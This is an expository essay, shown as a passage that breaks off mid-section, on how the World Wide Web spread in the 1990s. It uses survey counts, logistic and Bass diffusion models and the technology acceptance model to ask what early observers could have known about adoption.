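# The Spread of the World Wide Web in the 1990s as a Precedent for Judging Whether a New Technology Will Be Adopted

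## How the World Wide Web reached ordinary users

The World Wide Web is a system of linked pages, stored on computers around the world, that people read with a program called a browser. Tim Berners-Lee, a British scientist, invented it in 1989 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, so that physicists could share information. At the start of 1993 most of its users were physicists and computer scientists. By 2001 about half of Americans used it. By then investors had also bid up the shares of Internet companies and sold them off.

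Commentators disagreed throughout the 1990s about whether the Web would matter to ordinary people, which makes it a good case for judging the prospects of a newer technology. What could an observer in 1995 or 1998 have known about whether the Web would spread, and which evidence deserved weight? Most of the evidence is American because the best surveys of the period are, and people in other countries may have come to the Web differently.

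### What a household needed in 1995

The Web runs on the Internet, but the two are different. The findings of fact in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft (U.S. District Court, 1999) define the Internet as a global network of many smaller networks, over which millions of computers exchange information, and the Web as a collection of pages on some of those computers. Most pages contain hyperlinks, which readers click to move to other pages. E-mail is a separate service that travels over the same network, and people can use it without a browser.

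In 1995, many people went online without using the Web. The Times Mirror Center, a polling organization that later became part of the Pew Research Center, surveyed 4,005 Americans for *Americans Going Online…Explosive Growth, Uncertain Destinations* (1995). Among those who went online, 53% used e-mail at least once a week, but only about one in five had ever used the Web. These Web users made up 3% of Americans. A year later, Pew Research Center (1996) found that 73% of online users had tried the Web. Counting everyone online as a Web user would therefore have been badly wrong in 1995 but roughly right a year later.

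Two kinds of company sold access. Online services such as America Online, CompuServe and Prodigy sold dial-up access to their own news, forums and entertainment, and were then adding wider access to the Internet. Internet service providers, or ISPs, sold little more than a connection. The household also needed a telephone line, a computer and a modem, the device that sends a computer's data down the line. According to the Times Mirror Center, 36% of households had a computer in June 1995. About 18 million homes had a computer with a modem, but in more than 8 million of them nobody used the modem. Many families had therefore bought most of the equipment, often for other reasons, before they showed any interest in going online.

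For everyone else, the computer was the largest cost. Even in October 1996, the Los Angeles Times' *Surfdom Starts With a Modem* priced a basic new computer at just under $1,200, a fast one at about twice that, and a good modem at around $100.

Users also had to pay for access every month. The Los Angeles Times' *Guide to Internet Access In Southern California* (1995) lists the same price for all three big online services, $9.95 a month for five hours and $2.95 for each additional hour. At that rate, 20 hours a month on America Online cost $54.20. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *How much should the Internet cost?* similarly put the bill for millions of users at $50 a month or more before flat fees replaced hourly charges. Netcom, a large ISP, charged $25 to open an account and then $19.95 a month for 40 peak hours and unlimited off-peak hours.

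People who chose the more expensive option probably did so for convenience. The Christian Science Monitor's *How On-Line Services Stack Up* (August 1995) praised America Online's simple interface and how well it integrated Internet access with the rest of the service, though the connection was slow. ISP customers had more to work out. Some accounts offered only typed commands. The Los Angeles Times advised that getting the most from a direct connection required a different type of account and a modem that could carry at least 14.4 kilobits a second. The Times Mirror Center found that nearly half of modem owners did not know how fast their modem was.

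### From CERN to Mosaic

Berners-Lee wrote his first proposal for the Web in March 1989. According to CERN's *A short history of the Web*, he and Robert Cailliau, a Belgian systems engineer, turned it into a formal management proposal in November 1990, and by the end of that year he had a browser and the first Web server running. A server is a computer that stores pages and sends them to whoever requests them. The first site described the project itself. Another early page led to the CERN telephone book, which gave staff a reason to use the Web.

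Berners-Lee's browser ran only on NeXT computers, which few people had. Nicola Pellow, a student on a work placement, wrote a simpler one that ran on any machine but displayed only text. Berners-Lee gave the software to colleagues in March 1991 and announced it to the world in August on Internet discussion forums called newsgroups. The first American server started up that December at another physics laboratory, the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Almost three years after the proposal, the Web was still a tool for specialists, and it competed with Gopher and WAIS, which also let people find information over the Internet. CERN credits the Web's success to its simplicity and to the decision to give it away, though CERN is not a neutral judge of its own decision.

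On 30 April 1993, two CERN directors, Walter Hoogland and Helmut Weber, signed a short document giving up all rights to the Web software. Dinmore (2023), in *30 years of a free and open Web*, quotes its central line: "permission is granted for anyone to use, duplicate, modify and redistribute it." From then on, anyone could set up a server or build a browser from CERN's code without paying a fee. CERN released the next version in 1994 under an open license, which let it keep the copyright while letting anyone use and change the software.

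The directors' stated purpose was to promote compatibility and common standards in networking, and nothing suggests that they expected the Web to become a mass medium. CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) traces the decision to the laboratory's 1953 founding agreement, which required CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. An observer reading the document in 1993 would have learned that the Web was free, but not whether the public would want it.

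Mosaic was the first browser to draw in the public. Staff and students at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois, wrote it for the Unix computers common in research. According to CERN's *First pre-release of the Mosaic browser*, Mosaic's first official release came on 21 April 1993, nine days before the CERN directors approved the free release of the Web. The free release therefore cannot explain why Mosaic was created, though it removed a possible obstacle for the companies that came later.

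Mosaic showed pictures as well as text, and users navigated by pointing and clicking. Versions for Windows and Macintosh followed in December 1993, so people with ordinary home computers could use it. It was free for noncommercial use. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *NCSA Web browser ‘Mosaic’ was catalyst for Internet growth* (2003) counts more than a million downloads in the first year and twice as many by 1995. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person may download several versions and stop using them all, and the university was celebrating its own product. The number of Web servers is better evidence of interest, because setting one up took work. CERN knew of just over 500 servers in late 1993 and counted 10,000 at the end of 1994, of which 2,000 were commercial.

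### Netscape, commercial traffic and Microsoft

Jim Clark left Silicon Graphics, the computer maker he had founded, in February 1994 without a clear plan. According to *The rise of Netscape* (Sprout, 1995), he first considered writing software for interactive television, which many in the industry expected to become the "information highway." He turned to the Internet because it already existed and millions of people were joining it every year. In April he founded Netscape with Marc Andreessen, one of Mosaic's creators, and they hired most of Andreessen's former colleagues from Illinois.

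Their browser, Navigator, appeared in December 1994. Netscape let academic and nonprofit users download it free and anyone else try it. The company earned its money from businesses, which paid for browser licenses and for server software that cost from $1,495 to $50,000. By July 1995, according to figures that Sprout took from the research firm Dataquest, two-thirds of the nine million browsers in use were copies of Navigator.

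That summer, as Netscape prepared to sell shares to the public, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1995) warned investors that the company could give "no assurance" that people with personal computers, at work or at home, would adopt the Internet for commerce or communication. Companies write such passages partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what the founders believed. The filing also listed security, reliability, cost, ease of use and access, and quality of service as unresolved issues. This list is more informative, since an outsider could have tracked each issue from year to year.

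The same filing includes an estimate from the research firm IDC that there were 38 million Internet users worldwide at the end of 1994. About 28 million of them had only e-mail and newsgroups, through their organizations' networks. Cortada, in *America's Love Affair with the Internet*, cites economists' estimate that 3 million people had Internet access in 1994. These estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, so they could support very different accounts of where the Web was heading.

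Meanwhile, the American part of the Internet was leaving government control. Its backbone, the main long-distance network linking regional networks, was the NSFNET. The National Science Foundation paid for it and reserved it largely for research and education. By 1989, its traffic was doubling every seven months, according to *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996), so the Internet was growing fast before anyone could browse the Web.

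The foundation loosened its rules in stages. In March 1991 it admitted the research arms of companies, provided they were engaged in open scholarly work, according to Living Internet's *NSFNET*. The Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone* reports that commercial networks set up their first exchange that year, to pass traffic directly to one another instead of through the NSFNET. The foundation then told the regional networks to buy their long-distance connections from commercial carriers by 31 October 1994. None met the deadline, but most eventually chose MCI or Sprint, and the backbone closed at midnight on 30 April 1995.

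Harris and Gerich, who helped run the network, describe that night as remarkably smooth. Households would have noticed nothing. ISPs had been opening around the country since the early 1990s, and the closure completed a change that had taken four years. The closure mattered for the Web because businesses could now reach customers over carriers that had no research-only policy.

Microsoft, whose Windows software ran most personal computers, entered the browser market late. Its chairman, Bill Gates, told staff in a 1995 memo that he assigned the Internet "the highest level of importance." In July of that year, the company released Internet Explorer, a browser built on a licensed version of Mosaic. Microsoft gave it away with Windows 95, and by 1998 it had overtaken Navigator, according to the Computer History Museum. In April 1998, The Christian Science Monitor's *What You'll Need To Start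 Out* told beginners that a new computer would probably come with a browser already on it.

Netscape had foreseen this in its filing, and had conceded that a browser inside Windows would make the Internet larger and more useful even as it hurt Netscape's own sales. Explorer probably brought some people to the Web sooner, but it cannot have started the growth, since Mosaic and Navigator already had millions of users when it appeared. Including a browser with Windows also made having one weaker evidence of interest in the Web. In early 1995 a person with a browser had usually gone looking for it, but by 1998 he or she might simply have bought a computer that came with one.

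### Adoption, usefulness and the claim to test

In research on how technologies spread, adoption means that a person or firm starts using a technology, as when a family buys a bread machine and bakes a loaf. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time, as when more and more families on a street buy bread machines. Retention is the share of adopters who keep using the technology. If ten families bought machines and four still bake with them a year later, retention is 40%. Perceived usefulness is how much a person believes that a technology will help with something they want to do, such as having fresh bread at breakfast.

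Home computers show why retention needs to be considered separately from adoption. In 1995, the Times Mirror Center found that 36% of American households had a computer, and another 9% had given up on computers and no longer owned one. Based on those figures, about one in five households that had ever had a computer no longer did.

Perceived usefulness has a different weakness in that people may misjudge what they have not tried. In a 1983 Louis Harris & Associates poll recounted by the Pew Research Center, 23% of home computer owners said that sending and receiving messages on their computers would be very useful, while 45% said it would not be very useful. Only a tenth of adults owned a computer, so the answers came from a small group of enthusiasts. In 1995, e-mail was the only thing that most people online did every week.

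A common explanation of the Web's success is that people found it useful, and that expert agreement about its future mattered little. Cortada, a historian of computing, writes that "useful technologies tend to get used." This explanation can become circular. If the only sign that a technology is useful is that people use it, the claim can never be proved wrong, and it doesn't help someone who has to decide early. A fair test needs signs of usefulness that an observer could have seen before most people had adopted the Web.

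Factors other than usefulness may also explain why the Web spread. CERN and the University of Illinois gave their software away, millions of families already owned modems, access became cheaper, and Microsoft put a browser into Windows. Cortada himself gives weight to what Americans could afford, their habit of paying monthly for telephone and cable television, and the way a network gains value as more people join it. The Web may have needed several of these conditions as well as usefulness. If so, an observer who looked only at usefulness could have correctly predicted that the Web would be adopted but been wrong by years about when.

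The part of the claim about experts also needs qualifying, because engineers did have to agree on standards for how browsers and servers would communicate. In 1994 Berners-Lee founded the World Wide Web Consortium to keep those standards open and common to everyone. But this was agreement about how to build the Web, and someone could know a great deal about that while having little to offer on whether the public would use it.

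## Counting the users and projecting their growth

An observer needed to know how many people used the Internet, and how quickly that number was growing, before asking whether they found it useful, but in 1994 nobody knew. The usual estimate was 20 to 30 million users, but that August the New York Times quoted John Quarterman, who tracked the network's size, wondering whether the real number was two or three million. Hoffman and Novak, two marketing professors at Vanderbilt University, responded about a week later in *How Big Is the Internet?* (1994). They thought researchers were counting machines when they should have been counting people. As Pew Research Center recounts, they compared the practice to estimating the American population by sampling buildings without checking what was in them.

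Equipment counts were also a poor guide to how many households were online. Until 1997 the Census Bureau asked families whether they had a modem, but not whether they had Internet access. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published the bureau's results. NTIA's *Falling Through the Net II* reported that 26.3% of households had a modem in 1997, and its *Household Access* later reported that only 18.6% had Internet access that year. Counting every household with a modem as connected would have overstated access by about 40%.

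### Random samples and volunteers

The Times Mirror Center counted online users through a telephone survey of 3,603 adults in May and June 1995. It chose the last two digits of each number at random, because directories listed only about 73% of households with telephones, and tried each number at least six times. It weighted the answers so that the sample matched the population by age, sex, education, race and region. It also interviewed 402 additional online users to describe that group in more detail, and made a further adjustment so that they didn't inflate the count.

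The survey found that 14% of adults, about 25 million people, went online. The Times Mirror Center estimated that 14 million of them went online from home and 11 million only from work or school. The margin of error for the full sample was two percentage points at 95% confidence, meaning that if the survey were repeated many times, about 95 in every 100 samples would come within two points of the true figure. This margin covers only chance variation in who was sampled, not errors from misleading questions or from differences between people who answer pollsters and people who hang up.

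Later surveys used similar methods, so their results can be compared over time. Pew Research Center (1996) put the share of adults online at 22% in September 1996, though its later publications give 23% for that year. The center's *The Internet Circa 1998* gives 36% for 1997, and its *The Internet News Audience Goes Ordinary* (1999) gives 41%, or 74 million people, for late 1998. For the 1998 survey, interviewers reached 2,000 adults and another 1,184 Internet users between October 26 and December 1.

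These figures include people who never used the Web. Of the 1,003 online users Pew interviewed in October 1996, 73% had tried it, up from 21% in June 1995. Since about 22% of adults were online by then, roughly 16% of adults had tried the Web, up from 3%. Over those 16 months, the online population grew by a little more than half, while the number of people who had tried the Web grew about fivefold.

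The 1995 survey also included some evidence that this might happen. The Times Mirror Center found that 53% of online users with modems running at 14.4 kilobits a second or faster had already used the Web. Owners of fast modems were probably keener on computers than most people, so the rest would not necessarily follow. Still, the figure suggested that slow equipment was part of the reason so few Americans had seen a Web page.

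Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology put a questionnaire on the Web. *Results from the Third WWW User Survey*, by Pitkow and Kehoe, reports 13,982 respondents between April 10 and May 10, 1995, several times as many as the Times Mirror Center had interviewed. But the respondents were volunteers who had seen a link on a popular page, an announcement in a newsgroup or an article in a magazine. People who rarely used the Web were less likely to come across the survey.

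In the same spring, the two methods gave different estimates of the share of American Web users who were women. Women made up 17% of Georgia Tech's American respondents. The Times Mirror Center found that 4% of men and 2% of women had used the Web, which implies that about a third of Web users were women. That estimate rests on rounded percentages and perhaps a hundred Web users in the main sample, so the true share could have been a quarter or two-fifths, but even a quarter would be well above Georgia Tech's figure.

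Pitkow and Kehoe knew that their sample could be biased and did not claim that it represented all Web users. They tried to check for bias by comparing how men and women had heard about the survey, found few important differences, and concluded that the sample was not critically biased by sex. This test cannot rule out bias, because it compares respondents only with one another, and the bias comes from the people who never responded.

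They also stated that their survey did not show how many Web users there were, but others still inferred a number. In June 1997 Hoffman circulated a news item which reported, based on a later Georgia Tech survey, that there were around 30 million Internet users and that growth was leveling off. Nielsen's estimate at the time was 50 million. Pew's figure for adults online rose from 23% in 1996 to 36% in 1997, so a reader who believed the item would have expected growth to level off while it was still rapid.

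### The dispute over the Nielsen count

People can disagree about an estimate even when it comes from a random sample. In August 1995 Nielsen Media Research, which produced American television ratings, conducted a telephone survey that it had designed with Hoffman and Novak for CommerceNet, a consortium of more than 130 companies interested in selling over the Internet. From 4,200 interviews, Nielsen concluded that 24 million Americans and Canadians aged 16 and over had used the Internet in the previous three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *At Last Some Credible Numbers on Internet’s Incredible Growth*. Nielsen attributed 22 million of them to the United States.

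In December Hoffman publicly disowned the result. Lewis (1996) covered the dispute for the New York Times in *In a Recount, Cyber Census Still Confounds*. Hoffman first argued that there were fewer than 10 million users in the two countries combined. In April 1996, after a fuller analysis with Novak and the biostatistician William Kalsbeek, she estimated 16.4 million in the United States and called Nielsen's figures "grossly inflated." Nielsen accused her of manipulating the numbers, and within days cut its estimate to 19.4 million. The three researchers published their analysis as *Internet and Web Use in the U.S.* (1996).

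| Americans, August 1995 | Nielsen, original | Nielsen, revised | Hoffman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the Internet | 22 million | 19.4 million | 16.4 million |
| Used the Web | 16.9 million | 14.6 million | 11.5 million |
| Bought something on the Web | 1.97 million | 1.9 million | 1.51 million |

All three columns come from the same interviews but weight them differently. Suppose that a pollster interviews 50 college graduates and 50 other people, and finds that 40% of the graduates and 10% of the others are online. The raw average is 25%. If graduates make up only 20% of the population, the pollster should give their answers less weight, and the estimate falls to 16% (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%). Early Internet users were unusually rich and well educated, so small changes in how analysts weighted income, education and age could change the estimate by millions of users. Nielsen's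 revision gave more weight to age and somewhat less to income.

Sunil Gupta, a business professor at the University of Michigan who had also seen the raw data, thought that both sides had made mistakes but that the survey was still probably the best available. The companies that had paid for it lost interest in the argument. A Xerox manager told Lewis that activity on his company's website was rising by 10% a month, a rate that triples activity in a year. Website traffic doesn't measure the number of people online, and a company that had already invested had reasons to be optimistic. But he was right that an error of a third in the count matters little for judging whether a technology is spreading fast, though it matters a good deal more for projecting future numbers.

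### What counts as a user

Many disagreements of the period arose from what the estimates counted, not from sampling. NNI collected the rival estimates for 1996, which ran from 7 million people using the Internet at home to 50 million adults with access to it. In Hoffman's reanalysis, an estimated 28.8 million Americans aged 16 and over had access to the Internet but only 16.4 million used it, according to the University of Houston's *The Internet Explosion*.

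Adding up the commercial online services' customer lists in 1995 would have counted some people twice, because 18% of subscribers belonged to more than one service. It would also have missed everyone who went online through an employer or a school. In 1996, Pew Research Center found that 40% of online users had no subscription of their own.

Three reputable sources gave figures for the end of 1998 that look incompatible. *Information and Communication*, by Kraut, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, cites a Mediamark Research estimate that 18% of adults had used the Internet at home in the past 30 days. NTIA reported that 26.2% of households had Internet access, and the Pew Research Center reported that 41% of adults went online.

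All three figures can be right because they measure different things. Mediamark left out people who used the Internet only at work or school, and people who had not used it in the past month. NTIA counted homes, so a connected home with four people counted once even if only one of them went online, and a home without a connection was not counted even if everyone in it used the Internet at the office. Pew counted adults who went online anywhere, including those who did so less than once a week.

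Counting only home use closes part of the gap. Pew found that 74% of Internet users went online from home at least some of the time, and 74% of 41% is 30% of adults, about halfway to Mediamark's 18%. The 30-day limit should account for some of the remainder, but probably not all of it, because Pew also found that 32% of users, or 13% of all adults, had gone online from home on the previous day alone, and a month's total should be well above a single day's.

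A similar gap remains between Pew and the government. NTIA's *Internet Access and Usage* counts individuals in the same December 1998 survey and finds that 22.2% used the Internet at home and 17.0% used it elsewhere. Some people did both, so the total was 32.7%. These percentages include children from the age of three, but leaving children out would not raise the total to Pew's 41%. NTIA's *Falling Through the Net* (2000) reports that 40.9% of people aged 25 to 49 used the Internet at the time, and only about 19% of people aged 50 and over.

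Telephone coverage explains a little more of the difference. Census interviewers visited homes, while Pew could reach only the 94% of households that had a telephone. If nobody in the other 6% was online, including them would have lowered Pew's figure to about 39%. The rest of the difference probably comes from the wording of the questions and from who agreed to answer. Wording can matter a lot. In three Pew surveys in 1998, the share of Internet users who said they got news online every week was 55% in April, 37% in November and 64% in December. Pew suggested that people were unsure what "getting the news" online meant, or that the news itself had changed.

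There is no fixed rate for converting the share of households with Internet access into the share of people who use the Internet. In August 2000, 23.5% of Black households had access, but 29.3% of Black Americans used the Internet. Among Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, the household figure was higher, at 56.8% against 49.4%. It is therefore better to follow one measure over time. Every series that could be followed from 1995 or 1997 rose steeply, but switching between series could produce almost any trend. A reader who took Pew's 36% for 1997 and NTIA's 26.2% for 1998 would have concluded that the Internet was shrinking.

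### The S-curve and its formulas

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the market fills. NTIA describes this pattern using two measures of growth. If the share of users in a group rises from 10% to 20%, it has grown by 100%, but by only 10 percentage points. Early on, percentage growth is high and the gain in points is small. In the middle of the curve, percentage growth slows while the yearly gain in points increases. Near the top, both decline. Reports that growth was slowing could be accurate even while more people than ever were joining.

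The simplest formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here y(t) is the percentage of people using the technology at time t, measured in years. K is the ceiling, the percentage who will eventually use it. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is the date at which use reaches half of the ceiling. The letter e stands for the mathematical constant 2.718. The same curve follows from a rule about yearly growth:

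dy/dt = r × y × (1 − y/K)

The left side of the equation is the speed at which use is rising. It depends on how many people already use the technology (y) and on the share of the market that is still open (1 − y/K). Growth is slow at first because y is small, and slow again when nearly everyone who will ever use the technology already does, because 1 − y/K is then close to zero.

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published a more detailed model in 1969. He separated people who adopt because of outside influence, such as advertising or news reports, from people who imitate those who have already adopted:

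dF/dt = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

F is the share of all eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and dF/dt is the speed at which that share is rising. The number p measures outside influence, and q measures imitation. Multiplying F by m, the eventual size of the market, gives the number of adopters. If nobody has adopted at time zero, the share at any later date is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p + q)t))

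Suppose that p is 0.01 and q is 0.5. At the start, 1% of the market adopts per year, entirely through outside influence. Once 40% have adopted, imitation adds 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percentage points, to the adoption rate, so 21% of the remaining 60% adopt per year, which is nearly 13% of the whole market. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic model, with q in place of r and m in place of K.

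Bass's distinction is useful for a network, since a person with e-mail gives friends a reason to get it too. But survey totals alone rarely show whether a new user was responding to an advertisement or to a friend. Both models also leave out people who stop using the technology. Bass was describing first purchases, whereas Pew counted current users, and its 1996 survey found nearly 200 people who had been online and no longer were. Four surveys are too few to justify a model more complicated than the logistic.

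### Projecting the year 2000 from the 1990s

To fit a logistic to two surveys, an observer first has to choose a ceiling. Suppose it is 100%, meaning that every adult will eventually go online. Rearranging the formula gives a quantity that rises in a straight line over time:

ln(y / (K − y)) = r × (t − t₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1995, with 14% online, the left side is ln(14/86), or −1.82. For 1997, with 36% online, it is ln(36/64), or −0.58. It rose by 1.24 in two years, so r is 0.62 a year. Three more years at that rate bring it to 1.28 in 2000, which converts back to 78% of adults.

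An observer who waited for the 1998 survey would have projected 65% for 2000, 13 points lower than the forecast made without it. With 41% online in 1998, the left side is −0.36. The left side had risen by 1.45 in three years, so r is 0.48.

Both projections were too high. Pew Research Center's *Internet use* puts the share of adults online in 2000 at 52%, averaged over the year's surveys. Part of the error comes from treating the surveys as exactly a year apart. The 1995 interviews took place around June and the 1998 ones around mid-November, a gap of nearly three and a half years. Using the correct dates lowers the estimated growth rate and reduces the projection for the middle of 2000 from 65% to 58%.

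The measured figure for the middle of 2000 was lower still, at about 47% of adults, 11 points below the projection. This is calculated from two reports on the end of that year. ClickZ's *Americans Increase Internet Use in 2000* reported that 56% of adults had Internet access, and the Pew Internet & American Life Project's *More Online, Doing More* (2001) put this at 104 million people, 16 million more than six months earlier. Sampling error cannot explain the whole gap. If the 1995 figure was two points too low and the 1998 figure two points too high, the projection falls to 53%, still above 47%. With the opposite errors, it rises to 63%.

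So the curve was too steep. The obvious fix is to lower the ceiling, since perhaps a fifth or half of adults would never go online. The table below changes only the ceiling, keeping the same two surveys and the correct dates.

| Assumed ceiling | Projection for mid-2000 | Projection for mid-2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58% | 92% |
| 80% | 55% | 77% |
| 70% | 53% | 68% |
| 60% | 51% | 59% |
| 50% | 47% | 50% |
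| Pew Research Center's measurement | about 47% | 68% |

A ceiling of 50% gives almost exactly the right figure for 2000, but its long-term forecast is far too low. Pew Research Center found 68% of adults online in 2005, 76% in 2010 and 96% in 2025. The best ceiling in the table for 2005 is 70%, which is also too low for the later years. One reason use grew past these ceilings is that the technology changed. Pew found that by 2014 two-thirds of cell phone owners used their phones to go online, which a ceiling estimated from people with desktop computers and modems could not have taken into account.

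Using more of the surveys would not have helped. If the 1995, 1996, 1997 and 1998 figures are treated as a year apart, a curve with a 50% ceiling passes within about two points of all four, while a curve with a 100% ceiling misses the 1997 figure by four points and the 1998 figure by three. An observer who chose the better-fitting curve would have concluded at the end of 1998 that the Internet had nearly finished spreading. But the two curves differ by only a few points over those years, and each survey had a margin of error of about two points, so the surveys could not show whether half the country or all of it would eventually go online.

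The marketing researchers Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed in 1997 that when analysts fit the Bass model to a short series, the estimated ceiling tends to land close to the latest observed level and then rise as new data come in. The Pew figures follow the same pattern. When 41% of adults were online, the best-fitting ceiling was around 50%.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the ceiling. Pitkow and Kehoe used three surveys, with about 1,300, 3,500 and 13,000 respondents, to predict how many people would answer the fourth. A straight line gave 18,000, a quadratic curve 30,000 and an exponential one 38,000. They also fitted a straight line to the share of women in the three surveys and suggested that the sexes could be equal in number by early 1997. The fit was very close (R² was 0.98, where 1 is perfect), but three points near a line are weak evidence that the next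 one will be. In Pew's random sample of late 1996, 58% of online users were still men.

### When a projection works

The same method did much better on the government's household figures. Access rose from 18.6% of households in October 1997 to 26.2% in December 1998. A logistic curve fitted to those two points with a 100% ceiling projects 40% for August 2000, when NTIA measured 41.5%. With a 50% ceiling, the projection is 36%. Cruder methods would also have come close. Adding the same number of percentage points each month gives 37%, and assuming constant percentage growth gives 43%.

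Household data may have forecast better here for three reasons, though two surveys and one success do not prove that they always do. The Census Bureau interviewed 48,000 households, many more than Pew's 2,000 adults, so sampling error distorted the trend less. The Bureau also asked about the same thing each time. Finally, the projection covered only 20 months, too short a period for the choice of curve to matter much.

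The two series also showed different trends. Pew's share of adults online rose by 13 percentage points between 1996 and 1997 but by only 5 between 1997 and 1998, which looks like a market beginning to saturate. But household access grew by 41% in the 14 months to December 1998, so someone who checked both series would have had good reason to doubt the slowdown. People who had first gone online at work may have been getting connections at home, which would raise the household figure without raising Pew's. Even so, that kind of growth would hardly suggest fading interest.

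Forecasters have to estimate the ceiling on adoption from something other than the growth curve, and surveys of people who are not yet online are the natural source. In 1998, according to Pew Research Center, 57% of people who did not use the Internet were not worried at all about missing something by staying offline. These unworried non-users made up about a third of all adults. A forecaster who assumed that they would never change their minds would have set the ceiling at roughly 66% of adults, but the share online in Pew's surveys had passed that by 2005.

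## Testing whether people find the technology useful

People can only guess whether they would value a technology they have never used, but users can say how much it helps them, and researchers can check whether they keep using it. In the 1990s, pollsters and academics collected both kinds of evidence about the Internet, and the two sometimes conflicted.

### The technology acceptance model

Fred Davis, an information systems researcher, developed the technology acceptance model (TAM) in the 1980s to explain why people use some computer programs and ignore others. The model starts from two beliefs, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. Davis limited perceived usefulness to the belief that a system would improve a person's performance at work. Perceived ease of use is how far the person believes that using the system would take no effort.

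*TAM and the World Wide Web* (Lederer, Maupin et al., 1997) describes how believing that a technology is useful and easy to use is supposed to lead people to use it. Suppose a company installs a new e-mail program. An employee who thinks it will save her time and be easy to learn forms a good opinion of it, so she intends to use it, and then she does.

In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) developed a questionnaire for each belief and tested both in two studies, with 152 users and four programs in all. People rate how likely each of six statements is to be true, for example that the program would help them work faster. The questionnaires had reliabilities of 0.98 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect, so people who agreed with one statement nearly always agreed with the other five. This consistency doesn't show that people were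 right about the program, because six similar statements would produce consistent answers even if they were wrong.

| Correlation with use | Current use (first study) | Expected future use (second study) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Perceived ease of use | 0.45 | 0.59 |

A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise together in a straight line. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one that goes along with variation in the other. In the first study, perceived usefulness accounted for about 40% of the variation in how much people used a program, and perceived ease of use for about 20%.

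Davis also found signs that ease of use affects how much people use a program mainly by making it seem more useful, since they can get more done with a program that takes less effort. On this view, people will put up with a good deal of difficulty to use something they need, but few will use a program merely because it is easy.

In the first study people reported their own use, and in the second they predicted it, so neither study recorded what they actually did. The second study's correlation of 0.85 is less convincing than the first study's result, because people who had just rated a program as very useful would look inconsistent if they then predicted never using it.

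### Tests on Web users

Researchers were slow to test the model on the Web. In August 1997, Lederer and colleagues knew of tests on e-mail, voice mail, word processors and spreadsheets, most of them favorable to the model, but could find none that covered the Web's usefulness and ease of use. They planned to survey at least 200 people who used the Web for work, asking each about the site they used most often.

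They eventually received 163 responses, which they analyzed in *The technology acceptance model and the World Wide Web* (2000). Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) cite that study among the evidence that the two beliefs predict the use of websites as they do the use of other software. But people who answer questions about a site they use for work have already adopted the Web. Their answers may help to explain why they prefer one site to another, but do little to explain why other people stay offline.

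Fenech's *Using perceived ease of use and perceived usefulness to predict acceptance* studied a more suitable group, 150 business students at an Australian university who all had Internet access but did not all use it. The model fitted their answers poorly, scoring 0.556 on a measure of fit where researchers usually look for at least 0.8. When Fenech added computer self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their ability to use computers, the score rose to 0.890.

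Confidence plausibly mattered, since going online in the 1990s meant dealing with modems, passwords and failed connections. But Fenech added confidence to the model after the original version had failed, and tested the new version on the same 150 students. Testing it on a second group would have been fairer.

The model also suited offices better than homes. In 1998 the Pew Research Center found that 52% of people who had started using the Internet in the past year went online all or mostly for pleasure, so better job performance would have mattered little to them. By 2003, according to Gefen and colleagues, researchers had extended the model with concepts such as playfulness and absorption in the task. These additions made the model more realistic but harder to test, since almost any reason for using a website could be added to it.

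### Beliefs before and after adoption

People's reasons for starting to use something may differ from their reasons for continuing. Karahanna, Straub and Chervany (1999), in *Information Technology Adoption Across Time*, compared these reasons in 1993 at a large financial institution in the American Midwest, where employees were moving from an older operating system to Windows 3.1. They sent questionnaires to all 977 people who used PCs there and analyzed the answers of 153 who had switched and 77 who knew about Windows but had not switched.

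People who had switched to Windows rated it more useful than those who had not, at 5.6 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Perceived usefulness was the only belief that helped to explain attitudes in both groups. Among people who had not switched, attitudes also depended on whether Windows looked easy, whether they could try it first, whether they had seen others use it, and whether its benefits were easy to see and describe. Among those who had switched, the only other belief that mattered was whether using Windows improved their standing with colleagues.

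Among people who had not switched to Windows, a good opinion of it did not predict an intention to adopt it. Their intentions depended on what managers, friends and colleagues thought they should do, although the statistical evidence for this was modest. Users' intentions to continue depended on their own attitudes and on how free they felt to stop. The finding about other people's opinions may not apply to households, because families don't answer to managers when deciding whether to go online.

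Karahanna and colleagues also describe a 1997 study of Web users by Ritu Agarwal and Jayesh Prasad that found a similar pattern. How much people used the Web depended on whether they had seen others use it, could try it out and found that it suited the way they worked. Perceived usefulness did not predict current use, but it did predict whether people intended to keep using the Web. Both studies suggest that perceived usefulness explains continued use better than it explains initial adoption.

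People in this research reported their own use. Random mistakes in those reports would make the correlations look weaker than they are, so self-reporting is a serious problem only if people who like a program also exaggerate how much they use it.

The objection that use may cause the belief is harder to answer. An employee who has to use a program every day gets better at it, and may come to find it useful for that reason. Karahanna and colleagues could not tell whether people's good opinion of Windows had led them to switch or had formed after they switched. Following the same people over time helps. Karahanna and colleagues cite one such study, in which Davis and two colleagues found that ease of use affected how much people used a program after an hour's experience but not after 14 weeks. The best test would measure people's beliefs before they had the technology and then record what they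 did with it.

### How much users would miss going online

Pollsters asked users how much they would miss the technology if they could no longer use it. The answers don't distinguish usefulness from enjoyment or habit, but pollsters can ask the same question about very different technologies.

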